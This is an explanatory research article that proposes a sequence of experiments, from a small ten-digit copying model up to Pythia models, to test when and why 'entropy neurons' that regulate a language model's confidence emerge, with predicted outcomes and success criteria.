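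Starting with the whole layer avoids assuming either answer. Removing the varying, unread part of the last feed-forward layer's combined output shows how much that layer regulates confidence in total. Restoring neurons one at a time, largest contribution first, then shows how many are needed to recover, say, 90% of the effect on loss. A layer of 256 neurons has only 32,640 pairs, so the experimenter can test every pair for neurons that matter only together. The same procedure works for attention heads, which could supply the unread length instead.

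If one neuron recovers most of the effect and passes the uncertainty tests, the model has an entropy neuron in the same sense as GPT-2. If recovering that much takes thirty neurons, the model still regulates confidence through the norm, but the direction they jointly write along describes the mechanism better than any single neuron does.

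## What should a bridging experiment include?

Nobody has published a study that trains a synthetic model, checks it for entropy neurons and then changes it step by step until it resembles a language model. Stolfo and colleagues call for research into what makes these neurons emerge. The following design is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and its predictions could be wrong.

### The smallest model

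The experiment starts with the ten-digit copying task, where the mark after each digit shows whether copying is 90% or 50% reliable. The model has a width of 64, one attention layer, a feed-forward layer of 256 ReLU neurons, a final RMSNorm and an unembedding with one row per digit, for a total of about 50,000 weights. There are only 20 contexts (ten digits times two marks), so the experimenter can compute the loss exactly, without sampling.

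The simplest form of this setup has a loophole. The mark's embedding is already in the residual stream where the model makes its prediction, so training could give the "unreliable" mark a longer unread vector than the "reliable" one. The larger norm would then lower confidence without any neuron. Moving the mark elsewhere in the sequence would not help, because attention would have to bring in a vector representing the mark, and that vector could also be longer for the "unreliable" mark.

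The experimenter can close the loophole by fixing two parts of the model at first and training everything else. The attention head always puts all its weight on the digit. The two marks have fixed embeddings of equal length that are perpendicular to each other and, at the start of training, to the digits' vectors. Only the feed-forward layer can then make the confidence in a copied digit depend on the mark.

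This version gives specific predictions. Suppose a mark's vector is unread and as long as the copied digit's. The feed-forward layer could halve the copied digit's logit lead in several ways:

| Solution | Total length written (× digit's length) |
|---|---|
| One neuron lengthens the "unreliable" mark's vector | 1.65 |
| One neuron writes in a new unread direction | 2.45 |
| One neuron halves the "reliable" mark's vector and another doubles the "unreliable" one | 1.5 |
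| Ten neurons each shorten one digit's vector | 6.2 |

With ReLU neurons, the weight-decay penalty grows in proportion to the length of the vectors they write, so it favours the shared solutions. The solution with the smallest penalty is an opposed pair of neurons, like the entropy and anti-entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. If training favours solutions with smaller penalties, the neurons' output vectors should align with the marks' vectors.

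A reasonable schedule is 50,000 steps of AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout. Under this schedule, an unused weight shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value. Before searching for learned neurons, the experimenter should confirm that the tests detect a planted neuron.

### Changing one factor at a time

Testing every combination of the factors would take 1,440 configurations. Changing one factor at a time takes 14, including the starting model.

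| Change | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm | The same mechanism at about the same strength | Far fewer runs learn it |
| Frozen scale, or no final norm | At least nine neurons adjust the logits directly, and unread writes fade | Unread writes that depend on the mark stay as large as before |
| Dynamic Tanh | Mostly direct corrections, with some saturation | One neuron corrects all ten digits in most runs |
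| 64 tokens | The mechanism still forms, using the few directions left | Most runs correct tokens separately |
| 1,024 tokens | Entropy neurons form later and are weaker | They form as early and are as strong as with ten tokens |
| Certain answers | Varying unread writes fade once the model is accurate | They persist despite weight decay |
| Reliability of 0.7 after both marks | Confidence does not depend on the mark | The model keeps a lasting difference in confidence |
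| Unequal digit frequencies | Direct corrections take over part of the work | The shared neuron's share does not change |
| Dropout of 10% | Little change with ten tokens | Many more or fewer runs learn the mechanism |
| No weight decay | More direct corrections and more useless unread writes | The same solutions in the same proportions |
| Tied embeddings | Little change, because the marks still supply an offset | The mechanism becomes much rarer |
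| Output bias | No change while digits are equally common | The mechanism becomes much rarer or commoner |

The frozen-scale model also checks the measuring code, because any measured effect of a write to the exact null space would indicate a bug.

The experiment should test unequal digit frequencies in two versions. In the first, some digits are more common in the input, but errors are still spread evenly. The correct logit gap is then the same for every digit, so any difference between digits comes from how often the model trains on each one. In the second, errors also follow the digit frequencies. The correct adjustment then differs between digits, so a shared neuron should do worse.

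Some factors probably matter only in combination. Dropout and weight decay may help a model create unread directions, but a model with a ten-token vocabulary and a width of 64 has them anyway. An output bias matters only when the frequencies are unequal. The experiment should therefore also include three combinations: a 1,024-token vocabulary with dropout, a 1,024-token vocabulary without weight decay, and unequal frequencies with an output bias.

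Combining 1,024 tokens with dropout would test Stolfo and colleagues' dropout hypothesis most directly. The hypothesis predicts that dropout produces both smaller singular values and stronger entropy neurons, but their comparison of two Pythia models covered only singular values. If dropout produced smaller singular values without stronger entropy neurons, something other than a lack of unread directions would be limiting these neurons.

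### Separating vocabulary size from its side effects

Increasing the vocabulary also changes the entropy of the correct predictions. The experimenter could adjust the reliabilities to keep the entropies constant, but this reduces the benefit of using the mark:

| Tokens | Reliabilities | Correct entropies | Loss saved by using the mark | Unread length needed (× prediction length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
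| 10 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.54 and 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.73 |
| 64 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 2.76 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 64 | 0.93 and 0.71 | 0.54 and 1.79 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 1.02 and 4.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 and 0.81 | 0.54 and 1.79 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The last column assumes no existing offset. Keeping the reliabilities constant fixes the benefit at 0.10, while keeping the entropies constant reduces it to about a quarter of that at 1,024 tokens. No single version controls for both, so the experimenter should run both versions. If entropy neurons become rarer in each, the range of entropies cannot be the only reason.

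Allowing only nine possible errors for each token would keep the entropies and the benefit constant. But the other 1,014 tokens would then be impossible answers, like illegal moves in Othello, so that version would penalise dilution.

A model with a width of 64 lacks the capacity to give all 1,023 wrong tokens equal logits for every copied token, so it cannot reach the best possible loss. To measure how much the model actually gains from the marks, the experimenter can train an otherwise identical model in which the marks are random and take the difference in loss between the two.

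Widening the model to create unread directions would also add capacity. A better control gives the 1,024-token model a width of 76 and prevents its unembedding from reading 12 of the coordinates, where the marks' vectors are also placed. The model then has the same 64 readable coordinates as before, plus a guaranteed null space. If entropy neurons appear in this model but not in the ordinary 1,024-token model, the difficulty is learning the null space. If they appear in neither, something else about the larger vocabulary is responsible, such as slower learning.

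Large vocabularies are harder to learn, so the experiment should compare models both at the same training step and when they have recovered the same share of their achievable benefit. The two entropy-matched versions and the model with the forced null space bring the total to 20 configurations.

### Letting attention compete

Once the restricted model works, the experimenter can also train the attention pattern and the marks' embeddings. Neurons will probably lose much of their role, because training can instead lengthen the "unreliable" mark's vector. If a single neuron still produced most of the effect on entropy in most runs, that would be strong evidence that training favours entropy neurons even when an easier solution is available.

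Two interventions can identify which route a model uses. The first runs the model on an unreliable context with the attention pattern from the matching reliable context. If confidence rises to the reliable level, attention patterns carry the signal. The second replaces the unread part of the stream just before the feed-forward layer with its average over all contexts, while the layer still receives its original input. If the difference in confidence between reliable and unreliable contexts disappears, that difference came from the mark's own vector or from attention.

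In a language model, forcing one head to attend to the start of the text serves a similar purpose. Stolfo and colleagues found that doing this to GPT-2 Small's main induction head lowered neuron 2870's activation during the first few tokens of a repeat but raised it later. Averaging over the whole repeat could therefore make the head appear to have no influence.

### From ten digits to ordinary text

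The later stages add the features of a language model in an order that keeps neighbouring stages comparable.

| Stage | Tokens | Width | What is new | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | Fixed attention and marks | Shared neurons, often in opposed pairs |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | Trainable attention and marks | The marks' own vectors take over much of the work |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | Two layers, and reliability that depends on context | Neurons regain importance |
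| 4 | 1,024 | 128 | Unequal frequencies and random background text | The model learns unread directions and token-frequency neurons |
| 5 | 256 | 128 and 512 | Children's stories, read as bytes | Stronger entropy neurons at width 512 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 512 | The same stories, read as words and word pieces | Weaker entropy neurons, unless dropout helps |
| 7 | About 50,000 | 128 to 1,024 | Existing Pythia models | Stronger entropy neurons in wider models |

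Stage 3 replaces the explicit mark with evidence from the text. The sequences contain repeated passages that can end at any point. The next token continues the repetition with probability 0.5 during the first two repeated tokens and 0.9 after that. The model has to infer how many tokens have repeated, which is harder to express as the length of a single embedding. Two of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons seem to respond to the same kind of evidence.

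In stage 5, the narrow byte-level model has no guaranteed null space under RMSNorm, while the wide one has 257 unread directions. The wide model also has more capacity, so the experimenter should adjust the number of layers until both models reach the same loss.

Other specialised neurons may appear from stage 4 onwards. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and Wang (2025) found groups of last-layer neurons in several model families that activate in a coordinated way, without forming separate clusters, and strongly influence the prediction of rare tokens. A large effect on the loss is therefore not enough to identify an entropy neuron at these stages. The search should also cover directions that several neurons share, since *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a pair of features in the weakly read directions whose activity closely tracks the output's entropy.

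Stage 7 needs no new training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine new training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. The smallest models have about 390 tokens per coordinate and the largest about 50, so the smallest should have the least room for unread directions. If the smallest models' entropy neurons were as strong as the largest models', crowding in the output layer would not explain why Pythia's entropy neurons are weak.

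A small vocabulary is a useful model of a large one if changes such as adding dropout have effects in the same direction at neighbouring stages. If the direction changes at some stage, the features added there are the first place to look for the cause.

### When should the neurons appear?

No published study has tracked entropy neurons from the start of training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which followed neurons that respond to the same inputs across five independently trained GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. The share of such neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and more than 90% of those in the last two layers still qualified at the next checkpoint. But the study did not analyse entropy neurons separately, and its first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training.

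The output layer changes much earlier than that. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) found that Pythia's unembedding reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse to show this period in detail, because after step 512 they come only at every thousandth step.

Other evidence suggests that a model should first develop neurons that move predictions towards the token frequencies of the training text, then copying, and then entropy neurons that respond to repetition. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds that Pythia's output embeddings encode these frequencies early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that models start giving better-than-random answers at around step 1,000, which is also about when earlier work found that induction heads form. Neurons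 that hedge copying have no use until the model can copy, so if these entropy neurons appeared before the induction heads, they would probably have formed for some other purpose.

The small runs can use checkpoints at doubling intervals up to step 512, then every 250 steps up to 5,000 and every 2,500 after that. New language-model runs should also save a checkpoint every 50 steps from 400 to 2,000. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would record the unembedding's smallest singular values, how much the last layer writes in directions the unembedding barely reads, and how much confidence depends on reliability.

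These measurements could show whether the null space or the neuron comes first, but not whether one causes the other. An experiment by He and colleagues provides a way to test that. They trained three 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, varying only the unembedding's learning rate. A higher rate made the unembedding develop earlier and had little effect on the final loss. If entropy neurons can form only once there are unread directions, raising this rate should make them appear sooner. If the neurons' own writes create the null space, raising the learning rate of the last feed-forward layer should have the larger effect.

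One such run takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or between a few hours and a day on one modern graphics processor. A 50,000-weight copying model should take minutes. He and colleagues trained each of their models only once, but a small research group could manage ten runs of a few configurations.

In Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the late collapse of the unembedding's singular values could also alter the null space. Van der Wal and colleagues saw performance drop at these sizes between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the experimenter should compare checkpoints from before the drop as well as the final ones.

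### How many runs, and what counts as success?

Small models can solve the same task with or without using normalization. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes training a small transformer ten times on a regression problem whose solution involves dividing by the variance of the inputs, then checking whether LayerNorm's scale supplied this division. The run with the best predictions showed only a low correlation between the two, so it apparently solved the problem another way. A single successful or failed run of the copying task would therefore be weak evidence.

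Language models trained with different random seeds give fairly consistent average results but differ in their details. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters and with sudden spikes in loss. Models that differed only in their random seed agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues had five replicas of each GPT-2 size but described the entropy neurons in only one replica of each size. Searching the other eight would be an easy first step.

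Ten runs per configuration would mean 200 runs of the copying model. If none of the ten contains an entropy neuron, the true share of runs that do could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If none of 30 runs contains one, that limit falls to about 10%, so the most important configurations should get 30 runs.

A run needs a fixed test for success, chosen in advance. In the restricted copying task, the experimenter can give a neuron the activation it would have had with the same digit and the other mark, and change only the unread part of its write. The formulas predict these increases in average loss:

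| Neuron | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| A single entropy neuron that makes the whole adjustment | 0.33 |
| The entropy-raising neuron of an opposed pair | 0.13 |
| A neuron that corrects one digit | 0 |

Exchanging the whole write of the neuron that corrects one digit would raise the loss by about 0.04, all of it from the readable part. A threshold of 0.10, which equals the total benefit of using the mark, is therefore reasonable. A candidate entropy neuron should also move confidence in the same direction for all ten digits, and exchanging only the readable part of its write should raise the loss by less than 0.01.

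The basic configuration succeeds if at least eight of its ten runs pass. To compare two configurations, the experimenter can count the passing runs in each. If the true pass rates were equal, a result of eight against two would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and eight against three about 7%. The experimenter should put a run in a separate category if a small group of neurons passes but no single neuron does.

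The correct probabilities are unknown for real text, so the later stages need a different test. The experimenter can exchange the candidate neurons' activations between passages that have the same most likely next token. The candidates pass if this increases the loss more than the same exchange does for any of 100 random sets of neurons with writes of similar size.

Before running these tests, the experimenter should check that each model has finished learning its overall confidence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that, at the end of pre-training, the mean entropy of the Pythia and OLMo 2 models equals their mean loss. The two are equal whenever scaling all the logits slightly up or down would not reduce the loss. A copying model with a clear gap between them needs more training or has too much weight decay. However, a model can pass this check without using the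 mark. For example, a model that ignored the mark and always predicted as if the reliability were 0.7 would have an entropy and a loss of 1.27.

### Working backwards from a language model

An experimenter can also start from a language model with known entropy neurons and remove the suspected requirements one at a time. LayerNorm is the easiest to remove first, because *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides a tested method for removing every LayerNorm in a model. This took 1.5 GPU hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL.

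The experimenter should freeze only the final norm and keep the others, so that any change in confidence has fewer possible causes. Each model also needs a control with the same fine-tuning and a working norm, because fine-tuning alone slightly reduced the effective null space in Baroni and colleagues' controls. If the experimenter penalises uneven vector lengths, both the frozen model and its control need the penalty. Freezing the norm should raise the calibration error. If calibration hardly changed, the model would have other ways to regulate confidence that need no shared scale.

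To reduce the vocabulary, the experimenter can keep only 500 of GPT-2 Small's output rows and score only the positions where one of those 500 tokens comes next. Separating the input and output embeddings allows the model to keep all its input tokens. The smaller unembedding leaves at least 268 unread directions under LayerNorm, and a random output vector would have a null-space fraction of about 0.59. Many more neurons would then look like entropy neurons in the weights, though the existing ones should still have the largest effects through the norm. If other neurons quickly took over, that would mean the original ones had their role because unread directions were scarce.

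Reducing dropout is less promising because further training may barely change these neurons' weights, as Du and colleagues found for post-training. Turning dropout off for a few hundred steps would probably change nothing, even if dropout was important when the neurons formed. Testing whether it was important would require training models from the start with and without dropout.

A more forceful test could destroy the null space by raising the 12 smallest singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding to the median value, excluding the all-ones direction that LayerNorm removes. The entropy neurons would then push individual logits strongly, and the loss should rise. Further training would show whether the model suppresses those directions again, moves the neurons' output elsewhere or shrinks the neurons. If it rebuilt a null space and the neurons resumed their role, ordinary next-token training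 would be enough to maintain the mechanism. If the neurons shrank and calibration recovered anyway, the model would have replaced them with something else.
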